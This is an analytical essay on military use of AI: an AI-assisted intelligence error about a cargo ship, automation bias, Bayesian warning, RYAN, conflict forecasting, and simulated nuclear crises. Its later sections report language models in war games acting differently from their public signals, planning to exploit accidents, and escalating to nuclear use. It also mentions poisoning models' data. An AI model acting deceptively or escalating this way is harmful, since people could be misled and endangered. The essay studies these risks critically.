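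The curve may not apply directly to military staffs, because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake and the advice was a label for a picture. A chatbot gives reasons, and a page of plausible reasons may be harder to resist. Still, the finding should concern any organisation in a hurry to get its people using AI, because a short introduction could move them from mild suspicion to the most credulous part of the curve. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) indicates how many people this could involve. Heavy users do not necessarily know when a model is likely to fail, so their number is weak evidence of where they are on the curve.

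Defense One describes January 2026 research at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that chatbots which flatter their users give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. An analyst who suspects a ship and asks a chatbot whether its cargo could serve a weapons programme may get an answer that only restates the suspicion in better prose. Nobody has published the question that the Special Operations analyst asked.

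### Whether a human decision is enough

People made every decision in the cargo case, which is the safeguard officials often cite in response to worries about military AI. A person chose to believe the chatbot, a person sent out the report, and other people ordered the preparations. Human control was still worth having, because people also stopped the operation. But since people were making the decisions throughout, their presence alone cannot explain why the error was caught at the end and not earlier.

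The officials who stopped the operation had checked the original evidence. Commanders who saw only the finished report could approve or refuse a boarding, but they could not judge the cargo. Human review is an effective check when the reviewer can see the original material, has time to read it, and can say no without being blamed for the delay. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Ornedo, complained that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire in targeting.

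When a staff uses AI to write more reports, commanders can receive more mistaken ones even if each report is more reliable. Suppose a staff writes 100 reports a month by hand and 5 per cent contain a serious error, so commanders receive five bad reports. With AI, the staff writes 1,000. Serious errors appear in 4 per cent of the drafts, and reviewers catch three quarters of those. The error rate falls to 1 per cent, but commanders now receive ten bad reports. If the reviewers are so overworked that they catch only half of the bad drafts, commanders receive twenty.

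These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefit that some of the 900 extra reports may contain true warnings nobody would otherwise have had time to write. They still show why a low error rate per report is not enough to tell whether the whole arrangement is safer. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources described similar errors before the cargo ship case, but no count of them is public.

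The volume of AI output will probably keep growing. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose technology the Pentagon plans to put on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making". Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies already use different tools under different safety rules. The Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, but sources told CNN there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

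### People misread intelligence without AI

A defender of these tools can fairly reply that analysts made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States confidently accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it at a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals.

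Six years later, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and picked the wrong building. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

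The strike on the girls' school in Minab is another relevant case, though accounts of it conflict. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans. Military Times relays CNN's reporting that Central Command built the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. People had failed to update the record, and a targeting system can pass on an old record much faster than a person can. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his view that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the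 work. Such a shortage is a problem for anyone relying on human review, because reviewers need to know the job.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A fair test would compare the number of errors made by analysts using AI with the number made by analysts working without it on the same material. Nobody has published such a comparison for intelligence reports like this one, so the cargo case cannot show that AI made American intelligence worse.

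The *Yinhe* dispute lasted more than a month, which left time for China to protest, for the two governments to negotiate and for inspectors to open the containers. Software speeds up the writing and circulation of findings, which in a crisis removes some of the time in which somebody might notice an error. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." CNN did not publish a timeline, so it is unknown whether this happened with the cargo ship.

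### Labels, reviewers and stated confidence

Labelling individual claims would be more useful than marking whole reports as written with AI. If officials expect every product to go through a chatbot, as one told subordinates to do, every report will carry the mark, and it will soon be of little use to readers. A label on each claim could show whether it came from the manifest, from an intercept, or from a model's inference that no document states. American rules for intelligence analysis already require analysts to describe their sources and to separate evidence from judgement. Under that rule, the nuclear claim in the cargo report would have appeared either without a source or with one that a reader could look up. There is little direct evidence that such labels change readers' decisions, and a model can cite a real document for a claim that the document does not support.

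The case for independent review is stronger. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accepted an AI suggestion, such as having them commit to their own answer first. In a task about nutrition, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did, but participants liked them less. An intelligence service could apply this approach by giving a second analyst the manifest and the intercepts without the chatbot's conclusion. Busy staff will be tempted to skip this step, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, which presumably include reviews of this kind.

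Stating confidence can also help, but the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Official intelligence reports are impersonal by convention, so the analyst's second use of AI, for formatting, could remove the first-person wording that makes doubt most useful. The doubt also has to match the model's actual accuracy, because if a model hedges every claim, the reader can't tell which to check first.

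Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence within days of CNN's story. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they want standards that "ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No service could meet that standard, and none has met it for human errors. A more practical rule would require more checking when a mistake could do more harm. Watching a ship more closely because of an unchecked report does little harm. But before forces take off to board a ship belonging to a nuclear-armed rival, someone who did not write the report should read the documents behind it. Washington could also ask Beijing about the cargo, which would be quicker with a standing incident channel between the two governments.

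The senators also asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to get unrestricted access to information about the Minab strike and the cargo-ship episode, and to find out whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. This may prove the more valuable request, because without that search the public mostly learns of errors that somebody caught and then described to a reporter.

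## Inferring a rival's intentions from data

Inspectors could have checked the Chinese ship's cargo by opening its containers, but no inspection can establish what a rival's leaders intend to do with a fleet, because the same movements fit several purposes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the same problem in missile warning. Software can compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles and use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false tracks. But whether the launch is a threat depends on the political and military setting, which the sensor data do not contain.

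In the days before the Iran war, for example, the American ships and aircraft in the Middle East fitted both a plan to attack Iran and a plan to frighten it into a deal. By 27 February 2026 the build-up had been widely reported, but American and Iranian negotiators were also talking in Geneva, and Omani mediators reported progress. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave five language models the news published up to that point and asked what would happen. GPT-5.4 treated the build-up mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that the deployment had become too large to withdraw without losing credibility. Gemini 3.1 Flash leaned towards war when asked about strikes and towards diplomacy when asked about sanctions.

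The bombing began the next day. Claude's answer was the more accurate forecast, but one outcome is weak evidence that it was better supported, since Washington could have had the same forces in place and still accepted a deal.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a government watches a rival's military exercises in case one of them is cover for an attack. To use invented numbers, 1 exercise in 1,000 hides an attack, and the government's warning software raises an alarm for 95 per cent of those exercises and 2 per cent of harmless ones. When the alarm goes off, the probability of an attack is only about 4.5 per cent, because there are so many more harmless exercises that most alarms are false.

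If one military exercise in 1,000 hides an attack, and software flags 95 per cent of those exercises and 2 per cent of harmless ones, an alarm has about a 4.5 per cent chance of being real, not 95 per cent. Out of 100,000 exercises, 100 hide an attack, and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless exercises, so only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because hidden attacks have a low base rate, which is how often an event occurs among comparable cases, before considering the evidence in hand.

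Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if an attack is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. The odds afterwards are 47.5 to 999, which is again a probability of about 4.5 per cent. The alarm is strong evidence, because it makes an attack about 45 times more likely than before, but an attack is still improbable.

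The probability that an alarm is correct depends as much on the base rate, meaning how often exercises hide attacks, as on the software. If 1 exercise in 100 hid an attack, the same alarm would mean a 32 per cent chance of attack, and if 1 in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. Nobody has a reliable count for any real pair of rivals, so two analysts can calculate correctly from the same alarm and still reach very different conclusions.

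Even a 4.5 per cent probability of attack can justify some actions. If being caught unprepared would be 100 times as harmful as running an extra patrol, the patrol is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent. But a pre-emptive strike ordered at 4.5 per cent would start a needless war about 21 times out of 22.

### A second sign

Suppose an agent now reports that the rival has moved blood supplies to field hospitals near the border, a step ten times more likely before an attack than during a harmless exercise. If the report is independent of the alarm, the ratios multiply, so the odds of an attack become 475 to 999 and its probability rises to about 32 per cent. American officials reported a movement of this kind in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Blood is a useful indicator because it spoils within weeks, so few armies would send it to an exercise.

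Suppose the second sign is an alarm from another program reading the same satellite images. When the first program has raised an alarm, the second also raises one 99 per cent of the time if an attack is coming and 95 per cent of the time if it isn't, because the two usually make the same errors. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04, so the second alarm raises the chance of an attack only from 4.5 to 4.7 per cent. A staff that mistook the second program for an independent source with the same record would multiply the odds by 47.5 again and arrive at 69 per cent. Offices that all work from one system, such as Maven, are especially prone to this mistake.

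### Too few attacks, and a baseline that moves

The 95 and 2 per cent in the example would have to be estimated from past cases. Harmless exercises are plentiful, so a government can measure the rate of false alarms fairly well. Attacks disguised as exercises are rare, so the catch rate is harder to estimate. If there were 20 on record and the software flagged 19, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 per cent to nearly 100. Across that range, the chance of an attack when the alarm sounds only varies between 3.6 and 4.8 per cent. The uncertainty matters much more when no alarm sounds, because at a catch rate of 75 per cent the software would miss one attack in four.

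The false-alarm rate is also less reliable than it looks, because engineers measure it mostly in peacetime. In a crisis, a frightened rival disperses aircraft, recalls sailors from leave and sends submarines to sea even if it has no plan to attack. Suppose such precautions raise the false-alarm rate from 2 to 20 per cent, and the crisis has raised the chance of an attack, before any alarm, to 1 in 50. An analyst who allows for the crisis but keeps the peacetime error rate will read an alarm as a 49 per cent chance of attack, when the correct figure is about 9 per cent. This seems to me the most dangerous of the ordinary errors, because the software is least reliable when leaders most want to consult it.

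*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that machine predictions get worse where data are sparse, with nuclear war as the extreme case, and concludes that commanders' judgement becomes more important. The premise is right, but the conclusion needs more support than the article gives it, because commanders have no experience of nuclear war either. People can, however, notice that a situation is unlike earlier ones and ask why, which a program trained to recognise fixed patterns may not do.

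### Deceiving the model

Everything so far assumes that the rival is not trying to manipulate the evidence. A rival planning an attack has a strong reason to try, and one way is to repeat threatening but harmless actions until analysts stop treating them as warnings. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home. Israeli analysts had grown used to this pattern by October, when the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise. Retraining a model on recent data can produce the same error, because each harmless mobilisation adds an example of threatening activity that did not lead to an attack.

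A rival can also falsify what sensors pick up, for instance with dummy vehicles, false radio traffic or ships that broadcast the wrong position. *Automating the OODA loop* adds data poisoning, in which an opponent corrupts the material a model learns from or reads. A language model that summarises news and social media is an easy target because anyone can publish text. A state that wants concessions may also stage the signs of an attack it does not intend to make.

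Deception also reduces how much a second sign adds to the evidence. An analyst would normally count a satellite image and an intercepted radio message as independent because they come from different sensors, but if one deception staff arranged both, they are a single piece of evidence. Using more kinds of sensor helps only to the extent that the rival finds it hard to fool them all at once, so the most valuable indicators are those that are hard to fake, which Jervis called indices. Keeping the model secret also helps, because a rival that learns which signs carry the most weight in it can avoid or stage them.

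### RYAN

The Soviet Union tried to use a computer to detect a surprise attack more than forty years ago. The effort was called RYAN, the Russian abbreviation for a surprise nuclear missile attack, and it included both a computer model and a worldwide search for warning signs. The main public source is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The United States released most of the review, which spells the name VRYAN, in 2015.

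The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed a computer model in the 1970s to compare Soviet power with that of the United States, and began running it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees fed it new data. The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The specialists considered 60 safe and 70 comfortable, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month.

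KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a drop in the model's score as a warning of war, even if none of its 40,000 elements was evidence of an American plan. A weak Soviet economy, for example, was about as likely whether or not Washington was planning a strike. Under Bayes' rule, that gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it was almost no evidence of a planned strike. The Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

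The search for signs had a different flaw, because officers had to report even when they had nothing new. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks on preparations for a nuclear attack. Its instructions to the London station covered banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Most of the London officers doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent what they were asked for. The station sent Moscow a top-priority cable "of strategic importance" about a cruise-missile exercise, although it had found the story in a British newspaper. It also reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters singled out that report for praise.

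Blood supplies on the Ukrainian border were a telling sign of war preparations in 2022, but blood collection in Britain in 1984 was worthless as a sign because British charities collect blood every year in peacetime. The reports Moscow received also repeated its own fears. Its anxiety led it to request more reports, which arrived without their sources, so nobody at headquarters could easily see how flimsy they were.

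### What happened in November 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it included new procedures and a simulated rise through the stages of alert. The Advisory Board found that Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Some air units stopped all other flights, and crews moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to delivery units. The alert was apparently over by 11 November. Censors removed much of the released text, so outsiders can check only part of this account.

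What Soviet leaders believed is much less certain. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 stated "strongly" that Moscow saw no genuine danger of imminent war, and treated its public alarm as propaganda. The board thought this badly overconfident and concluded that the fear was real, at least among some leaders. A 1997 CIA study also judged genuine fear closer to the truth than disinformation. But the board conceded that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. The historian Simon Miles went further in 2020, arguing that there had been no war scare over the exercise at all.

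RYAN is a fair example of a badly designed warning system, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that a computer nearly started a nuclear war. According to one report, whose source the censors removed, the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40. The board found no sign that the model was linked to military plans, and it could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. Even the computer's location is unclear. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said it was in the Ministry of Defence, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

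The American analysts had made the opposite mistake to Moscow's by settling on one explanation and explaining away the facts that did not fit. The board wanted estimates on such questions to give each serious possibility two weights, one for how likely it was and another for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, for example, an analyst could have thought Soviet fear was probably staged and still advised against exercises that would look like an attack if the fear was real. The board thought the officers running Able Archer were right not to respond to the Soviet alert with one of their own, but that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

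### Conflict forecasting since then

Researchers now publish their forecasts of violence and check them against events. The KGB could not check its forecasts this way because the war it was trying to predict never happened. The best-known public system is ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which predicts monthly deaths in armed conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87 per cent of country-months have no such deaths, and that the figure rises to 99 per cent for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. In an earlier contest, most of the models did worse on the usual measures than a rule that predicted no change. Even the sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful, where a warning would be most useful.

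For the next contest, the organisers asked 13 teams to give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single number. An average can hide the risk of sudden large-scale violence. A place with a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths in a month has 1.2 expected deaths, about the same as a place where one person dies every month. The teams had data up to April 2024 and had to forecast July 2024 to June 2025, so the outcomes could not have been in any model's data.

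Conflict forecasting has improved. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) presents models built from decision trees that beat the standard benchmarks in nearly every test across six years and ranked first in a forecasting contest's category for small squares of land. The models estimate the chance of any deaths separately from the number of deaths if there are some. Some systems still overpredict. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) shows a ViEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023 that predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares passed that threshold. The paper was promoting a rival method, which predicted eight such squares, so this case may not be typical.

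American intelligence officers in Afghanistan used a similar tool, called Raven Sentry, to predict insurgent attacks on provincial and district centres, drawing on past attacks, the weather and open sources. Thomas Spahr, an army officer who had served in the intelligence headquarters there, later put its accuracy by October 2020 at about 70 per cent. The project ended with the American withdrawal in 2021. We can't tell from the accuracy figure alone how useful the warnings were, because if insurgents attacked on three days in ten, a tool that never gave a warning would also be right 70 per cent of the time. Raven Sentry also had a steady stream of attacks to learn from, which rivalry between major powers does not provide.

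### How good language models are at geopolitical questions

The best AI systems match or nearly match the best people at general forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The top system came from Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. These systems break a question into smaller ones, search for recent news and combine the answers of several models.

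The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that it is unfair to say a human team has lost when it stopped competing two years ago, though the firm sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. Dominus (2026) raises a better objection in *The copier line*. On questions taken from prediction markets, entrants are given the market's current price, so a system could do well by copying it. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on Metaculus, a separate forecasting platform.

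A forecaster can also score well on such tests while knowing little about war. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 40 ForecastBench questions on conflict data, such as whether battles in a country would exceed their usual level in the next 30 days. The answer was yes for only five, so a forecaster who always said no would have been right on 35. The answer was no for all 20 questions about a tenfold spike, which resembles a crisis between rivals more than an ordinary month does.

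The Iran test asks questions closer to those a government would want answered. Li and colleagues wrote 42 questions about 11 moments in the first days of the war and compared the models' probabilities with what had happened by mid-March. On their scale, perfect forecasts score 1 and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects such as gas prices, but 0.67 both on the war spreading and on political signals and leadership. They were better at predicting how a closed strait would affect energy markets than what a government would do next.

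The scores are a rough guide. The scale overrates confident answers that happen to be right, and the study presents the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning. Developers have also released stronger models since then. But the gap between the scores on economics and on intentions is what one would expect if the difficulty lies in the evidence. If so, better models will narrow the gap but not close it.

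### Will models predict too much war or too little?

Some critics expect AI warning systems to raise too many false alarms. Developers may deliberately set the alarm threshold low, because a missed attack is worse than a wasted patrol. Language models are trained on news and history books, which cover crises that ended in war far more than those that ended without one. Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, because the training data would otherwise contain too few attacks to learn from. If nobody corrects for this afterwards, the classifier will greatly overstate the probability of an attack. A score of 90 per cent from such a model corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, so if only 1 exercise in 1,000 hides an attack, the real probability is under 1 per cent.

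The opposite worry is that models will underpredict war because wars are rare. If 99 per cent of the training cases are peaceful, a model that always predicts peace will be right in 99 per cent of them. Human analysts are also tempted to predict no change, which the Advisory Board said is always the safest prediction.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, found both false alarms and missed escalations, with GPT-4o making both errors. She asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in the following month, giving them only the country's name and the dates. In seven countries that the English-language press largely ignores, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o predicted it in about 145 of the same cases. In Belarus, Iran, Israel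 and Poland, which get heavy coverage relative to their level of violence, GPT-4o never predicted escalation and missed all five instances, including Israel in October 2023.

The models' forecasts seem to have reflected the country's reputation rather than conditions in the month in question. A simple statistical formula that used recent violence, and was not told which country it was forecasting, did better overall than either model. It caught all five escalations in the heavily covered countries but also raised about 17 false alarms. Giving the language models recent counts of violent events made their overall results worse. Both models were old by 2026 and neither could search for news, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current systems. But the test does show that even a single model may not consistently predict too much or too little escalation.

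The Iran forecasts are also mixed. Before the first strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. A few days into the war, when nine countries were already involved, all five gave high probabilities that it would spread further. On the questions asked at that point, two of the five did worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent would have.

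If a model errs in a consistent direction, its errors can be corrected given enough past cases. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring* (2026) tested models that sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into types, then adjusted the models' stated probabilities to match how often they had been right. This cut a standard measure of error by an average of 17 per cent in Nigeria and 27 per cent in Cameroon. The paper describes the adjustment as mandatory because the unadjusted probabilities could set off many false alarms. The method works for incidents that happen every week, but there are almost no past cases of one nuclear-armed state attacking another, so a government cannot find out in advance whether its warning model will overstate or understate the risk. It can still decide, before a crisis, which precautions it would take at a 5 per cent chance of attack and which it would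 refuse to take even at 50 per cent.

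## Language models in simulated crises

After estimating the chance of an attack, a government must choose a response, and its staff may ask a language model for options. Real crises are rare and mostly secret, so there is almost no public evidence of what models recommend in them. Researchers have therefore put models into invented crises and recorded their choices. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment that attracted the most press attention.

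### Payne's nuclear crisis game

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had the larger nuclear arsenal and a cautious young president. State Beta had the larger army and an unpredictable, risk-taking premier. The two states deliberately resembled Washington and Moscow around 1960. The games used seven scenarios, ranging from a test of an alliance to fear of a nuclear first strike.

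On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then issued a public signal and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both came from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder ran from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

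The two sides moved simultaneously. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, broadly in proportion to the gap between the rungs, and a large enough lead won the game. On the nuclear rungs, each move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

### Signals, actions and accidents

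Claude's actions matched its signals 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When actions and signals differed, Claude usually did more than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 more often did less, and Gemini did more about as often as it did less.

Payne counted a match whenever the action was within 50 points of the signal. That margin is generous at the bottom of the ladder, where a state that announced comprehensive sanctions (30) and launched a ground advance (70) would count as having kept its word. The nuclear rungs are further apart, so a single step there can count as a mismatch. This uneven standard weakens Payne's finding that Claude was reliable at low levels and deceptive once the crisis turned nuclear. He also grouped moves by the level of the action, and high-level actions will naturally include most of the cases in which Claude exceeded its signal. Across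 all its moves, Claude exceeded its signal somewhat more often (18 per cent) than it fell short (11 per cent).

According to Payne, each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted that turn. A signal could therefore build or ruin a reputation, but it could not warn the opponent before that turn's move. In a real crisis, a government can read a rival's statement, wait and reply. The nearest equivalent in the game was a conditional threat ("if you do this, I will do that"), which the opponent could take into account on the next turn. Payne counted 285 of these, and the opponent de-escalated after 27 per cent of them.

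Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider disclosing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents read the accidents as deliberate. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. Silence was not clearly a mistake, since an opponent had little reason to believe a claim that an escalation was accidental. Still, an adviser built on one of these models might not suggest explaining an accident to the other state.

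### What deadlines changed

Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2's play changed the most with a deadline. Its median peak was 175 in open-ended games, the level for deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines.

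After GPT-5.2 had shown restraint, its opponents' forecasts of its behavior were badly wrong near a deadline. In one game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but Gemini still forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 then launched an all-out nuclear attack.

Part of the change comes from the game's fixed end. If play stops after turn 15, nobody can respond to a nuclear strike on that turn, and nobody has to govern a country the next day. GPT-5.2's stated rationale for one such strike was that there was "no future turn to recover". A real ultimatum also has a deadline, but the war continues after it.

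The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. One prompt included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He is still right that officials who test a model only in slow-moving crises may learn little about how it behaves in an urgent one.

### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

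Press reports reduced Payne's study to one figure, 95%, but disagreed about what it measured. Payne's paper contains both versions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the figure for nuclear signalling, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* used it for actual use of the weapons, in 20 of 21 games.

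Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against its copy. Converted from Payne's percentages, the number of appearances that reached each level was:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic strike (850 or more) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
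| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Two sides played each of the 21 games, and only one of these 42 appearances stayed below nuclear signalling. The 95 per cent figure is therefore correct when it refers to games in which both sides signalled, which was 20 of the 21.

The figure for nuclear use is less certain, because Payne counted every action that scored 450 or more. That includes two threats. At 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a final warning. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat and neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games, and neither side used one later, nuclear use occurred in 17 games, or 81 per cent. The true figure is therefore between 81 and 95 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's actions to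 it from lower rungs.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", a figure that is a share of games rather than decisions. Two players made about 658 choices over 329 turns. Payne lists 28 choices with a value of 450 or more that were followed by another turn, and final turns could add at most 42. That puts the rate between roughly 4 and 11 per cent of choices, including some that were only threats. With about 31 choices in an average game, even a 5 per cent chance per choice would lead to at least one such choice in four games out of five.

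### The concessions that no model made

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes used less force. The most accommodating action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to yield, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Territory went to the side on the higher rung, and no ending rewarded a settlement, so proposing a ceasefire lost territory unless the opponent proposed one too. The models were not shown the scores, but they were shown how territory shifted after each turn. The prompts also encouraged escalation, and the alliance scenario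 included a warning that weakness would cause a "cascade of defections". One rule rewarded first use of a tactical nuclear weapon, because until one side had used one, threats against cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat.

In 1962 Kennedy could offer to remove missiles from Turkey because Moscow had something to give in return. Payne's game did not allow such trades, so it is weak evidence that a model advising a president would never propose one. However, the rules do not fully explain the lack of concessions. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though escalation would have gained territory. It is odd that a model that accepted gradual losses of territory never tried even a symbolic concession.

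### Earlier experiments and ways to reduce escalation

Two studies from 2024 shaped this line of research. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five models control invented countries in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in hard-to-predict ways. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

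In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether ordinary users could reduce this tendency. They reran part of the Rivera game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight countries over 14 simulated days. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each version ten times.

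| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 57% |

The instruction about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Giving the model facts about escalation had far less effect than telling it what to consider before acting.

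These changes are easy to make and have large effects, but they don't fully meet a government's needs. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. The escalation score also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, a limitation that Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a model that always advised giving way would score very well. And if a sentence or two can make a model much more cautious, an impatient official can presumably write one that makes it much less cautious.

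Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because its developers had done little to train it away from harmful answers. But it may also have been an easy test, if models with weak default tendencies are easier to steer. Ten runs per version of one small model can justify trying the same instructions on other systems, but they are weak evidence for a policy conclusion.

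### Models as advisers

A military staff would use a model to advise a leader, not to replace one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) told eight models to act as advisers on nuclear decisions and gave them 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, the company with the Thunderforge contract.

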